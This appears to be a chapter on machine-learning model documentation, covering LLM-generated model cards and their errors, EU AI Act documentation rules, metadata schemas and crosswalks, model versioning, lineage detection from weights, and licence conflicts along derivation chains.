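If model cards are incomplete because they take effort to write, a language model could write them. *Automatic Model Card Generation Using an LLM* describes two systems. MCTidy rearranges an existing card into the standard sections, and MCGenie writes a new card from the files that accompany a model.

To test MCGenie, the team removed the cards from the 48 models that had long ones. They gave Gemini 2.5 Pro each model's remaining readable files, such as configuration and code, and the model's paper if there was one. Gemini had to fill in a template of eleven sections, cite a file for every statement, and write "Insufficient information" where the files didn't contain the answer.

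The researchers also used language models to check the output. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5 looked for errors, and GPT-5 settled disagreements. They found no errors in 26 of the 48 cards (54%) and flagged one to three faulty sections, usually one, in each of the other 22. These results may somewhat overstate the cards' accuracy, because Gemini was checking its own output and the models saw only the files that each card cited, so a statement that contradicted another file could pass. The researchers did not verify the reported errors by hand.

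The errors were of three kinds:

- About 60% did not match the cited file, for instance a wrong dataset size or learning rate.
- About 23% were guesses. One card inferred a model's language specialisation from its name.
- About 17% cited something the judges could not confirm, in some cases because they had not received the whole file.

Sometimes the sources conflicted. The paper on the speech recogniser Whisper describes audio input with 80 frequency channels, while the configuration file of a later version specifies 128. MCGenie used the paper's figure, so a user who trusted the card would prepare the input wrongly for the later version.

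The generator also found facts that human authors had left out. It described how the developers prepared the evaluation data for 28 of the 48 models, compared with 12 in the original cards, and gave a decision threshold for 15, compared with 3. Some of these entries may be among the errors. It found licences for only 23 models, compared with 34 in the original cards, probably because many authors state the licence only in the card, which the team had removed.

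The generator took most of its information from papers. When the team repeated the test without papers for the 26 models that had one, the generator left the section on training datasets empty for 17 models and the section on results by single factors empty for 23. Removing the configuration files changed little. The reliance on papers limits how much a generator can help across the whole site, because Erfan and colleagues found a link to a paper for only 13.5% of downloaded models. Models with neither a paper nor a declared dataset also had the weakest existing documentation. Only 7% of them mentioned technical limitations, compared with 49% of models with both. The generator is therefore likely to work best for models that are already better documented.

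#### What the models invent

MCTidy's instructions were to rearrange the text of each card without changing the content. It kept a median of 93.8% of the facts in each card and put nearly everything in a suitable section, but it added or distorted something in about 10% of the subsections. The worst two were intended users and ethical considerations, each with problems in 15 of the 48 cards. Where a card named few users or none, MCTidy often added a list such as researchers, developers, businesses and educators. In ten cards it copied the template's description of the ethics section into the section itself. For one DeepSeek model, it added broad claims about safety practices that were not in the original card.

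A wrong learning rate is easy to check against a file. An invented safety practice is harder to detect because it resembles hundreds of real ones, and only the developers can say that it never happened.

*MetaGAI* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested card generation on a larger scale. The team collected 2,541 cases in which a paper, a GitHub repository and a Hugging Face page all describe the same model or dataset. Several language models drafted a reference card from all three sources, and a larger one merged the drafts and checked them against the originals. People reviewed samples. The systems under test then generated the card from the paper alone. Three language models rated how faithful each result was to its source, and the team counted how many fields of the reference card it had filled.

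| System, for model cards | Faithfulness (1 to 5) | Reference fields filled |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct | 4.50 | 79% |
| GPT-5-Mini | 4.32 | 22% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 4.10 | 19% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 3.97 | 73% |

Zhang and colleagues describe a fundamental trade-off between faithfulness and completeness. The table shows this trade-off for some pairs of systems, such as GPT-5-Mini and Gemma, but the most faithful system was also the most complete. That system used the same Qwen model that had selected the evidence for the reference cards, and a larger Qwen model was one of the three judges, so part of its lead may reflect tendencies the models share.

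On average, the systems filled over 70% of the reference fields for plain facts such as model details and performance, but under 50% of those for ethical considerations. Giving one system all three sources instead of only the paper made almost no difference. Zhang and colleagues conclude that it had trouble finding facts scattered through long documents. Neither team tested the strongest models of late 2026, which are probably better at this. Zhang and colleagues advise treating a generated card as a draft for a person to review.

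### Facts that nobody wrote down

Better models will not help with every gap. Take four facts missing from the invented Hospital A's card:

| Missing fact | Where it is now | How a generator could get it |
|---|---|---|
| The image size the classifier expects | In the configuration file | By reading the file |
| Why A left out blurred X-rays | In the memory of two radiologists | By asking them |
| Sensitivity for men over 60 | Nowhere, but A has the test results and the patients' ages | By doing the calculation |
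| Sensitivity at another hospital | Nowhere | It can't, until somebody runs the test |

The systems described here work only on the first row. The second row requires an interview. A language model could conduct it, but would have to ask specific questions. "Which X-rays did you exclude, and why?" would get a better answer than "Are there any limitations?"

For the third row, a language model with access to A's patient-level results could write the code and produce the 85% within minutes. But it would then be evaluating the classifier rather than documenting it, and A's staff would have to check the calculation as they would any other analysis. The last row needs new X-rays from patients A has never seen. A generator would be most useful there if it wrote "Insufficient information", because a fluent paragraph about expected performance elsewhere could persuade B to skip the test.

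## Documentation required by EU law, and translation between schemas

Most developers can leave a model card empty without any penalty. In the European Union, providers of general-purpose models, such as the language models behind chatbots, have had less freedom since 2 August 2025, when the documentation rules of the AI Act began to apply to them. A provider has to write three descriptions of the same model:

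| Document | Main contents | Who may read it |
|---|---|---|
| Technical documentation (Annex XI) | Intended tasks, acceptable-use policy, architecture, number of parameters, licence, design choices, data, and the computation and energy that training took | The EU's AI Office and national authorities, when they ask |
| Information for builders (Annex XII) | Much of the same general description, plus hardware and software needs, the maximum size of inputs and a shorter account of the data | Companies that build the model into their own AI systems |
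| Summary of training content | The coarse public form described earlier | Everyone |

The authorities get the most detail. Under Annex XI, a provider must give reasons for its main design choices and explain how it obtained, selected and cleaned its data. For models with systemic risk, the most capable class, it must also describe its tests, their results and any deliberate attempts to make the model fail. A model normally belongs to this class if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations.

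Annex XII lists information for companies that build products on someone else's model. If a software company uses another firm's language model to build an assistant for writing radiology reports and sells it to Hospital B, the software company is entitled to this information, but B is not, because it only uses the finished product. The information has to give builders a good understanding of the model's capabilities and limitations, but the list does not include test results, so even the software company might not learn how often the model is wrong.

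The Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025, contains a Model Documentation Form that combines both annexes. The form marks which items are for the AI Office, national authorities or companies that build on the model. Companies that sign this part of the Code promise to answer builders' requests within 14 days in normal circumstances, and to keep old versions of the form for ten years after the model's release. The Code also encourages them to consider publishing some of the contents.

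Models on the EU market before August 2025 must comply by 2 August 2027. Open-source models are exempt from both annexes if the licence lets anyone use, change and redistribute them, and if the weights, the architecture and information on how to use the model are public. A licence that allows only non-commercial use does not qualify. Models with systemic risk are not exempt, and open-source models still need the training summary. Hospital A's classifier is again outside these rules, though it may need separate documentation as a medical device.

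### MLDCAT-AP: the legal lists as metadata

Providers can meet these duties with an ordinary text document. MLDCAT-AP, the Commission's profile, has separate fields for many of the same items. A profile selects terms from existing vocabularies and adds rules, such as which terms are mandatory. This one extends DCAT-AP, which European data portals use to copy records from each other automatically. According to the European Commission's *Introductory webinar on MLDCAT-AP* (2024), the Commission developed the new profile because platforms could not easily exchange models without shared definitions.

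The first version, from January 2023, came out of a pilot with OpenML, a platform for sharing datasets and experiments. The legal items came later, according to the release history on the Commission's Interoperable Europe portal. An update in February 2025 covered the annexes, and one in September 2025 covered the Code of Practice. Version 3.1.0, from May 2026, has 49 properties for a model, six of them mandatory: name, identifier, version, creation date, at least one file and at least one training dataset.

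| | FAIR4ML 0.0.1 | MLDCAT-AP 3.1.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Mandatory properties for a model | None | 6 of 49 |
| Training data | Optional link | Mandatory link to a record with a title, a description and a collection date |
| Licence and intended use | Optional | Optional |
| Risks | Free text | A separate class, with fields for probability, severity and mitigation |
| Test results | No property | Text in the model's record; structured scores only in the record of a run |
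| Automatic checks | None in the schema | Published SHACL rules and an online validator |

The mandatory properties overlap only partly with the legal duties. SEMIC cites the Act or the Code for three of them (name, file and training data) but gives no legal basis for the other three. Licence, intended use and architecture are optional, although Annex XI requires them. Making them optional is reasonable for a catalogue that also has to accept small models like Hospital A's, but it means a record can pass the validator and still be far from what the law requires.

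MLDCAT-AP lacks suitable fields for a few items in the Act. Annex XI requires the amount of computation used in training, but the profile apparently has fields only for training time and energy. Annex XIII lists criteria for systemic risk, including the number of registered users. The matching property in MLDCAT-AP takes a person or organisation instead of a number, so, read literally, it requires an entry for each user rather than a total.

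MLDCAT-AP's mandatory fields also cause problems. Every file needs a download address, but companies that only sell access to a closed model have no file to offer, and these companies have the heaviest legal duties. A record must also identify the model's training data, but most open models on Hugging Face declare no dataset. They could not get a valid record until someone found out what they were trained on or entered invented information.

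#### A risk in separate fields

MLDCAT-AP's class for risks follows the AI Act's definition of risk, which combines the probability of a harm with its severity. Hospital A could describe its classifier's weakness like this:

```
"it6:hasRisk": {
  "@type": "it6:HarmRisk",
  "dct:title": "Delayed treatment",
  "dct:description": "A missed pneumonia moves down the reading queue.
                      Men over 60 and women under 60 are most affected.",
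  "it6:probability": "15 in 100 pneumonias missed in these groups",
  "it6:severity": "Depends on the longest wait at each hospital",
  "it6:mitigation": "Set a maximum wait for every image"
}
```

Only the title and the description are mandatory. Because the fields are separate, a program can list every risk that has no mitigation, but it can't rank risks, since probability and severity are recorded as text. No field records who is affected, so the older men appear only in the description. The model's record also has text fields for bias and limitations, and another hospital might put the same warning in one of those.

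#### Where the scores go

The model's own record has one text field for evaluation results. Structured scores, with a value, a sample size and a standard deviation, are recorded as part of a run, as emissions are, and a run has no link to the model's record. A run must also include a file of predictions with a download address. Hospital A's file would contain predictions for 2,000 patients, and the hospital could offer it only behind a login, if at all.

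### Inventories for security

An AI bill of materials (AIBOM) extends the inventory of a product's software components to include models and datasets. Software companies keep these inventories so that when somebody finds a security hole in one component, they can look up every product that contains it. The two main AIBOM formats are CycloneDX, which OWASP maintains, and SPDX, a Linux Foundation project that also publishes the licence list used in Hospital A's FAIR4ML record.

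Suppose someone discovers malicious code in one release of the public image model that A's classifier is built on. If Hospital B keeps AIBOMs for the software it runs, its security staff can search them for that release and find the classifier within minutes. B would use a FAIR4ML or MLDCAT-AP record earlier, when choosing a model.

CycloneDX and SPDX were designed for security, but both have more room for test results than FAIR4ML 0.0.1. CycloneDX can store a metric with its value, its confidence interval and the part of the data it applies to, so it could hold A's 85% for men over 60. SPDX has a field for the decision threshold. Such fields help little when the software that writes the inventories doesn't fill them in, as the 97,940 inventories described earlier show.

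### A crosswalk for one classifier

Someone who wants to search Hugging Face, FAIR4ML and MLDCAT-AP records together has to translate between them. The usual tool is a crosswalk, a table that maps the properties of one schema to those of another. This small one covers five facts about the invented classifier:

| Fact | Hugging Face header | FAIR4ML 0.0.1 | MLDCAT-AP 3.1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Creator: Hospital A | No field, but the account name is in the model's address | `author` | `creator` |
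| Task: pneumonia or no pneumonia | `pipeline_tag`: image-classification | `mlTask`: binary classification | No property in the model's record |
| Training data: A's X-rays | `datasets`, for data on Hugging Face | `trainedOn` | `trained on` |
| Licence: Apache 2.0 | `license`: apache-2.0 | `license`: identifier from the SPDX list | `licence` |
| Accuracy: 90% sensitivity | A number with its metric and test | No property | `evaluation results`, as text |

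If a program translates the Hugging Face header into FAIR4ML and then the result into MLDCAT-AP, the five facts fare as follows:

| Fact | Hugging Face to FAIR4ML | FAIR4ML to MLDCAT-AP |
|---|---|---|
| Creator | Loose match | Exact match |
| Task | Loose match | Lost |
| Training data | Exact match for public datasets, but A's field is empty | Exact match for the link, but the dataset's record may be invalid |
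| Licence | Exact match | Exact match |
| Accuracy | Lost | Nothing left to translate |

A Hugging Face account identifies only the model's uploader, who may not be its creator, so a program translating the metadata to FAIR4ML should put the account name in `sharedBy` and leave `author` empty.

**Task.** "Image classification" is broader than "binary classification", because it also covers models that sort photographs into a thousand categories. MLDCAT-AP has a detailed class for tasks, inherited from OpenML, but only a run can link to it. A program could save the term as a keyword, but nothing would mark it as a task.

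**Training data.** Suppose A's staff add the missing link to their X-rays by hand. The Croissant record shown earlier has a title and a description, but MLDCAT-AP also requires the date the data were collected, and the record has only a publication date. If a program copied the publication date into the empty field, the record would meet the requirement but give the wrong collection date.

The licence is the easiest fact to translate, because most of Hugging Face's short licence codes correspond to entries in the SPDX list. However, Hugging Face also allows the value "other", which has no SPDX equivalent.

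A direct translation from Hugging Face to MLDCAT-AP would preserve the 90% accuracy figure, at least as text. Translating through FAIR4ML loses it, even though the Hugging Face and MLDCAT-AP schemas both have a place for it.

### Why translation is hard

Gesese and colleagues reviewed eleven metadata standards in 2025 to see how well they could work together. They gave each standard 1, 0.5 or 0 points on each of five criteria: relevance to machine learning, adoption by research platforms, precise meaning for software, alignment with the FAIR principles, and maturity. The eleven included DCAT, the general vocabulary that MLDCAT-AP builds on, but not MLDCAT-AP itself.

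| Standard | Relevance | Adoption | Precise meaning | FAIR | Maturity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model cards | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| FAIR4ML | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| ML Schema | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| MEX | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Croissant | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Schema.org | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| DCAT | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Many people write model cards and few write FAIR4ML records, although software can reliably interpret only the FAIR4ML records.

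The scores are the team's own judgement on a coarse scale, and some are debatable. Model cards get full marks for FAIR alignment, for example, although a card in ordinary prose does not meet the principle that metadata should use a formal language. The adoption scores are the most informative. All six formal vocabularies for machine learning models and experiments in the survey, including FAIR4ML, ML Schema and MEX, scored zero, which suggests that getting platforms to use a vocabulary has been harder than designing a good one.

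The survey also lists the obstacles to combining records from different platforms:

- Schemas use different names for the same property. Schema.org has `author` where DataCite, the schema behind many DOIs, has `creator`.
- People use different words for the same value. One developer's "classification" is another's "categorization" or "label prediction".
- Records differ in detail. One may name the language model LLaMA, while another specifies LLaMA-7B or LLaMA-13B, which are different models.
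- A common term can be ambiguous, and "accuracy" is the main example.
- Much of the information is buried in readme files, model cards and papers.
- Many records say little about where a model or dataset came from and how it has changed.

"Accuracy" can refer to the validation data or the test data. For a model that ranks several possible answers, it can mean that the first answer was right or that one of the first five was. In medicine it also gets confused with sensitivity. Hospital A's classifier was right about 1,800 of 2,000 patients, so its accuracy is 90%, which happens to equal its sensitivity. A program that mixed up the two would still produce the correct number. A useless classifier that never flagged anybody would be right about the 1,600 healthy patients in the same test, so it would have 80% accuracy and zero sensitivity. A catalogue that put one developer's accuracy and another's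 sensitivity in the same column could make the useless classifier look nearly as good as A's.

Experts usually write crosswalks by hand in spreadsheets, which Gesese and colleagues describe as slow, error-prone and hard to scale. A newer format called SSSOM makes each mapping readable by software. It records the two terms, whether they match exactly or one is broader, who made the mapping and how confident they were. A program could then accept exact matches automatically and send loose ones to a person. Large-scale use is still rare, because an expert has to decide how the terms in each pair match.

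### MLentory: collecting records after publication

MLentory, the search registry from ZB MED in Cologne, starts from whatever developers have already published. Solanki, Quiñones and colleagues (2024), in *MLentory, an FDO registry for machine learning models*, presented the first design and gave the reason for it, which is that each platform stores the same metadata in its own way. The system works in five steps:

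1. **Extraction.** A separate program for each platform downloads the records. Hugging Face and OpenML each have their own, and NFDI4DS's *MLentory* describes the results as temporary tables.
2. **Transformation.** Another program converts these tables to FAIR4ML.
3. **Loading.** A third program adds the converted records to the registry, updates old ones and resolves conflicts, according to the project's notes in Ecosyste.ms' *mlentory-etl-pipeline*.
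4. **Storage.** One database holds the newest version of each record as a knowledge graph, which people can query in SPARQL or download. A second one keeps the older versions.
5. **Search.** Users can type a question in ordinary language. A language model picks out the key elements, expands the query and suggests filters.

If Hospital A deleted the sentence about older men from its Hugging Face page, or changed the licence, Hospital B could look up the earlier version in MLentory, provided MLentory had captured it.

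MLentory could take the classifier's licence, task and base model straight from the header. The warning about older men is harder to extract because it is in the card's text. In their conference slides, *MLentory*, Quiñones, Rebholz-Schuhmann and Castro (2025) list extraction from such text among the parts they still want to improve, by testing more language models, selecting better passages and writing better prompts.

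The abstract of the deRSE25 talk *MLentory* (2025) describes the databases and software tests in some detail, but it doesn't give the number of records or an error rate for the conversion, and neither do the slides or the service page. MLentory therefore shows that somebody can build such a pipeline, but there is no measurement of how far B could trust the results. A reasonable test would be to have people compare each field in a few hundred converted records with the original page.

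### AI4EOSC: checking records before publication

The scientific cloud platform AI4EOSC avoids much of this work by controlling what enters its catalogue. A researcher there publishes a model as a "module", which packages the model with its code. The process has four steps:

1. The researcher writes a metadata file with fields such as title, summary, description, DOI, tags and links to the data and weights. The platform gets the licence and the modification date from GitHub.
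2. Whenever the researcher changes the module, an automatic pipeline checks the file against the platform's schema.
3. The pipeline packs the software into a container if the code has changed, makes sure that the release is archived on Zenodo, and notifies the catalogue.
4. The catalogue's interface delivers the metadata as JSON-LD or in Turtle, another text format for linked data, and can map it to MLDCAT-AP.

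The last step came out of a pilot with the Commission that ended on 31 August 2025. Interoperable Europe describes the mapping as fully automatic, so researchers keep writing the same file and don't need to know that MLDCAT-AP exists.

Automatic mapping can't supply missing facts. If a researcher gives no link to the training data, the exported record lacks a property that MLDCAT-AP requires. The platform also has trouble translating between versions of its own schema. The instructions for its software, copied in Ecosyste.ms' *AI4 Metadata utilities*, show a sample file that passes the check for version 2.0.0 but fails the one for version 1.0.0 because it lacks the required field `date_creation`. A command converts old files to the new version, but the developers warn that the conversion is incomplete and a person has to finish it.

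The paper on the platform, *AI4EOSC*, reports that three scientific communities have adopted it, but not how many modules it has exported or how many exports failed validation. The developers still plan to add a standard protocol that would let other catalogues collect the records automatically, and they describe full use by outside software as an open challenge.

Their paper argues that it is hard to make models FAIR by adding metadata at the end of a fragmented process. It says one platform should control how researchers build, version and publish a model, so that it can record the facts as they arise. AI4EOSC's provenance system supports this argument, because it gathers information from training logs and build software without extra work for the researcher. The developers could also convert the result to FAIR4ML. But most models are on sites like Hugging Face, which don't check metadata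 this strictly, and for those a service like MLentory is the only option.

### One schema or several

A single common schema would save much of the work of translation. For ten schemas, experts would have to write ten crosswalks to the common schema instead of 45 to connect every pair. Someone also has to update a crosswalk whenever either schema changes, and MLDCAT-AP alone has had five releases since January 2023. Europe's data portals, which have used DCAT-AP for about a decade, are the best precedent for a common format, but public bodies run most of them and have an obvious reason to cooperate. Hugging Face and the large AI companies have no comparable reason, and the AI Act doesn't give them one, because it prescribes no metadata format.

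The other difficulty is that people need metadata for different purposes. A regulator wants to know about training computation, a security team wants checksums, and a hospital wants results by patient group. A schema that serves everyone becomes very large. MLDCAT-AP already has 58 classes, whereas the first draft of FAIR4ML added only one to schema.org. A busy hospital is likely to leave most of a long form empty. Specialists also keep designing new schemas when the existing ones don't fit, as Čop et al. and Beer et al. did, so a new common schema might only add to the number.

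Gesese and colleagues favour a combination of formal mappings, automation and expert checks. In the crosswalk above, identifier, creator, licence, training data and base model have close equivalents in FAIR4ML and MLDCAT-AP, so the two schemas could share these properties now and still differ elsewhere. Loose matches, such as the task, can use mappings that a person has reviewed.

Test results need a common definition first. If one schema stores the metric, the threshold and the patient group, and another allows only a sentence, translating between them loses the details Hospital B most needs. FAIR4ML and MLDCAT-AP would each have to add a structured result attached directly to the model. CycloneDX's metric, which records a value, an interval and the part of the data it covers, would be a sensible starting point.

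## Identifying a model, its ancestors and its licence

The fields for identifiers, base models and licences map well between schemas, but authors still have to enter the right values. Hospital A could identify its hypothetical classifier in four ways, each of which lets Hospital B prove something different.

| Identifier | What it refers to | What Hospital B can prove with it |
|---|---|---|
| Repository name, such as `hospital-a/pneumonia-classifier` | Whatever files are on that page today | Where it got the classifier |
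| Revision hash | All files in the repository at one moment | Which weights, settings and card belonged together |
| File checksum | The exact contents of one file | That its weights file is identical to the one with that checksum |
| DOI | A registered description of the model | Which published model it cited |

Model repositories on Hugging Face use Git, which keeps the history of every file and gives each saved state of a repository its own hash. With that hash, a user can go back to an earlier state as long as the repository exists.

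A checksum also works without the platform, because B can calculate it on its own computer. But B can show that it has A's file only if A published the checksum. Converting the weights to another file format changes the checksum, even if the classifier still gives the same scores.

According to Hugging Face's *Digital Object Identifier (DOI)*, the description registered with a DOI includes the model's web address, version and creation date. A copy of this documentation hosted by the computing project BOINC AI adds that a new DOI belongs to the current revision. A model would therefore need another DOI for its next version.

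### One name, changing weights

Suppose B tests the classifier in March and is satisfied. In May, A retrains it on more X-rays and replaces the weights file, but keeps the name and the card. B later moves to a new server, and its software downloads the newest files. The new weights produce slightly lower scores, so at B's old threshold the classifier misses more cases of pneumonia. Nobody at B has a reason to test it again. B could have avoided this by setting its software to load only the March revision.

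Names rarely help to identify a model. In *Towards Semantic Versioning of Open Pre-trained Language Model Releases on Hugging Face*, Ajibode, Bangash and colleagues (2024) found a version in only 6.64% of 52,227 language model names. They read a sample of 384 names by hand and counted 148 naming patterns. Software developers usually reserve a new major version number, such as v2, for changes that could break other programs. But the team found no significant difference between the kinds of change in major and minor model versions, so a user can't infer much from the number.

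About 41% of the 1.28 million file changes in these repositories affected weights, though many of those were probably part of the first upload. *Analyzing the Evolution and Maintenance of ML Models on Hugging Face* (2023) reports that 71% of models had fewer than five saved changes, and that the median time between changes was 27 minutes, while the mean was 52.6 days. Most authors apparently make a few edits in one sitting and then stop, so the danger for B comes from the minority who edit the model again months later.

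Developers who keep a model on both GitHub and Hugging Face can also update one and forget the other. *On the synchronization between Hugging Face pre-trained language models* (Ajibode, Bangash and colleagues, 2025) covers 904 such models. Changes on GitHub took an average of 15.82 days to appear on Hugging Face, and some never did. The developer of one Indonesian language model corrected model names and updated the card on GitHub in the summer of 2020, but the Hugging Face page stayed unchanged for three months. The study matched changes by time and type, not by content, so the real gaps may be larger.

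When an author publishes a new version of a model separately, they can enter it in the old model's `new_version` field, and Hugging Face then shows a banner on the old page. This doesn't help when the author overwrites the old files instead.

A name can also be wrong from the start. *I see models being a whole other thing* (2023) describes a program that checks a model's name against its structure. The program correctly identified the general type of model 99% of the time, but the task only 76% of the time.

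### Four ways to derive a model

FAIR4ML's `fineTunedFrom` links a model to its parent, but developers have several ways of making one model from another.

| Method | What the developer does | Does "fine-tuned from" fit? |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | Trains all or part of the parent further | Yes, though the link may not identify the parent's revision |
| Adapter | Trains a small set of extra weights that run together with the parent | Partly, because users also need the parent itself |
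| Quantization | Stores the parent's weights at lower precision, for instance in 8 bits instead of 32 | No, because there may be no further training |
| Merging | Combines the weights of two or more models | No, because a list of parents leaves out the proportions |

A vague link to the base model causes the most trouble for an adapter. *Model Publishing & Model Cards* (2026), a course page, tells students to name the exact base model and revision, since an adapter made for one set of weights may work badly with another. For a quantized model, the important missing fact is the precision. If someone compressed A's classifier to 8 bits, its sensitivity might no longer be 90%.

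Hugging Face handles these cases better because it records the type of relation as well as the parent, and its `base_model` field accepts a list. It still has no field for the proportions in which the parent models were merged.

Long chains of derivation are common enough to matter. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) found that 7% of downloads went to models derived from other derived models. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) found that a parent model's card was on average about twice as long as its child's, so a user of the child often needs the parent's card too.

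A model's parent is sometimes no longer available. Horwitz, Kurer and colleagues (2025), in *We Should Chart an Atlas of All the World's Models*, identified 33,870 models that others had built on, and 1,612 of them no longer existed on Hugging Face. One was the original release of the image generator Stable Diffusion 1.5, whose removal left 3,038 broken links. If the public image model disappeared, B could still run A's fine-tuned classifier, which contains all the weights it needs, but would lose the base model's card, licence and list of training data. An adapter would stop working unless somebody had kept a copy of the parent.

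### An atlas of models

Undocumented parents are a bigger problem than deleted ones, because fewer than 30% of models on Hugging Face have a documented parent, though many of the rest were derived from one. Horwitz and colleagues propose a "Model Atlas", a graph in which each point is a model and each arrow leads from a parent to a child. Software would infer the missing arrows from the models' weights.

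This is possible because fine-tuning usually changes weights only slightly, so a child stays close to its parent. The method works roughly as follows:

1. It measures the distance between every pair of models, using a sample of about 100 neurons from each.
2. It groups models that lie close together into families.
3. It treats exact copies and quantized models as childless. In the documented part of the site, 99.41% of quantized models had no children.
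4. It assumes that parents came first. Upload dates fit this in 99.73% of documented pairs.
5. It checks whether neighbouring models look like successive snapshots of one training run or like separate experiments from one parent, and links them in a chain or a fan accordingly.

For merges, the method takes the parents from the card if the merging software has listed them there.

Horwitz and colleagues tested the method on three families with known parentage:

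| Family | Correct parents, atlas method | Correct parents, earlier method (MoTHer) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 79% | 33% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 80% | 19% |
| Stable Diffusion 2 | 85% | 51% |

This is a large improvement, but errors accumulate over generations. If each link is right 80% of the time and the errors are independent, a chain of three links is entirely right only about half the time (0.8³ = 51%). The test families were also all documented, and undocumented models may follow different patterns.

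People can also use the atlas to infer missing facts. If most of a model's siblings have the same licence, the model probably has it too, and this guess was right 85% of the time. B could use such guesses to decide which models to investigate, but they don't give B permission to use those models.

The paper's best-known figure, that over 60% of models on Hugging Face have no card, looks too high. The paper elsewhere gives the share as over 50%. Laufer and colleagues looked for the cards of 1.86 million models and found them for 67%, so about a third had none. Automatically generated cards may explain part of the difference, since the shortest card in their collection has 11 characters. The case for the atlas doesn't depend on this figure, because a card may not name the model's parent.

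### Recovering ancestry from weights

Interest in such methods grew after public disputes. In July 2025 an anonymous group compared Huawei's Pangu Pro MoE with Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B. It used a method like the one in *Intrinsic Fingerprint of LLMs* (2025), which measures how much the weights vary in each layer and compares the resulting curves. The two models' curves had a correlation of 0.927, compared with about 0.3 to 0.7 for unrelated models. Huawei denied deriving its model from Alibaba's.

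Bin Adil and Aamir (2026), in *modelDNA*, recount this dispute and present a tool that anyone can run. It reads 100 to 300 megabytes of a model, rather than the full 15 gigabytes that is typical, and compares the sample with 37 base models. In a test on 15 real models whose makers had documented their origins, it identified the right parent for all 13 whose parent was among the candidates and made no false matches. Fifteen models are too few to establish how rare false matches would be across millions.

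The tool can also recover the proportions of a merge. Suppose Hospital C fine-tuned the same public image model as A, and somebody merged the two classifiers. Here are two of their many weights:

| | Base model | Hospital A | Hospital C | Merged model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First weight | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.57 |
| Second weight | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.26 |

Subtracting the base model leaves only what each hospital's training changed. A raised the first weight by 0.10, and the merged model has 0.07 of that, or 70%. C raised the second by 0.20, and the merged model has 0.06, or 30%. The merge was therefore 70% A and 30% C. Real training changes nearly all weights at once, so the tool finds the proportions that best fit about 500,000 of them. Without the subtraction, the parents would be almost identical and the fit would be mostly noise. For one published merge, Bin Adil and Aamir recovered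 the proportions to within 0.011.

A model that isn't a merge can resemble one. Adding an irrelevant second parent improves the fit by about 0.25 on the tool's scale, compared with about 0.4 for a real merge that was later fine-tuned. The tool reports a merge at 0.30 or above, which is only about 0.05 more than the improvement from an irrelevant parent.

Two papers from August 2026 distinguish relationships between models in more detail. *Who Built This Model?* (2026) distinguishes models of independent origin from those in the same series and those with the same base. In *Training Leaves Traces*, Thakur and Khoury (2026) separated fine-tuned, merged, pruned (with some weights removed) and quantized descendants from unrelated models without error on their benchmarks. Their score is symmetric, so it can show that two models are related but not which came first.

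Their method also correctly treats distilled models as unrelated by weight. Distillation trains a new model on another model's outputs, so the two may behave alike without sharing any weights. None of these tools can detect distillation that the developers haven't disclosed. The tools also need access to the weights, so they can't be used on most commercial models.

A dishonest developer can make detection even harder. *Attesting Model Lineage by Consisted Knowledge Evolution with Fine-Tuning Trajectory* (2026) criticises an earlier method because it needs the fine-tuning data, which somebody hiding a model's origin is unlikely to share. Altering a model's weights has also defeated fingerprints that had seemed robust. Hospital B is more likely to encounter an honest author who left a field empty, and these tools are already useful in that case.

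### Licences along the chain

Once B knows a model's ancestors, it has to check their licences as well as the model's own. The common types are:

- **Permissive** licences, such as Apache 2.0 and MIT, allow almost any use if people keep the licence text and copyright notices.
- **Copyleft** and **share-alike** licences require modified versions to carry the same or compatible terms.
- **Non-commercial** licences forbid commercial use.
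- **AI-specific** licences, such as those for Google's Gemma and Meta's Llama models, add rules about what people may do with the model, and often require developers to pass these rules on.

Training data have licences too, but the effect of those licences on the model is less clear. In the United States, training on copyrighted work without permission can count as fair use. Courts decide this case by case and have ruled both ways.

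Suppose a university released the public image model under CC BY-NC 4.0, a non-commercial licence. The chain could then look like this:

| Model | Licence on its page | Problem |
|---|---|---|
| The university's public image model | CC BY-NC 4.0 | None |
| Hospital A's classifier, fine-tuned from it | Apache 2.0 | A has offered commercial rights that the university never gave |
| A company's quantized copy, part of a paid product | MIT | The company relies on A's label and repeats the mistake |

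If Hospital B buys the product, it will see only permissive licences. But A can license only its own contribution, so the university's condition still applies to the base model's weights. Correcting A's label to CC BY-NC 4.0 would make the record accurate but would not make the product lawful. The company would need the university's permission, or A would have to retrain its classifier from a different base model.

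B's earlier query checks only the licence in a model's own record, so it would miss this problem. Two more lines would retrieve the ancestors' licences:

```
?model     fair4ml:fineTunedFrom+  ?ancestor .
?ancestor  schema:license          ?terms .
```

The plus sign makes the software follow the link repeatedly, to the parent, grandparent and so on. The search stops at the first model without a link, and returns no licence for an ancestor whose record lacks one.

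If the public image model had carried Gemma's terms, A could have fixed the problem more easily. Those terms permit many commercial uses, but developers have to give recipients a copy of the terms and pass on the restrictions. Laufer and colleagues found that when a child of a Gemma-licensed model had a different licence, that licence was most often Apache 2.0 or MIT, neither of which contains such restrictions.

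### How often licences conflict

Besides Laufer and colleagues, two teams have compared licences along many chains. *From Hugging Face to GitHub* (Jewitt, Li and colleagues, 2025) follows licences from datasets through models to applications. *Hidden Licensing Risks in the LLMware Ecosystem* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) does the same for software built on language models.

| What the study compared | Result |
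|---|---|
| 320,065 pairs of parent and child models (Laufer) | 15% had different licences |
| 79,667 links from datasets to models (Jewitt) | 17.5% in conflict |
| 362,424 links from models to applications (Jewitt) | 35.5% in conflict |
| Chains of software, language models and datasets (Wang) | 52% had at least one conflict |

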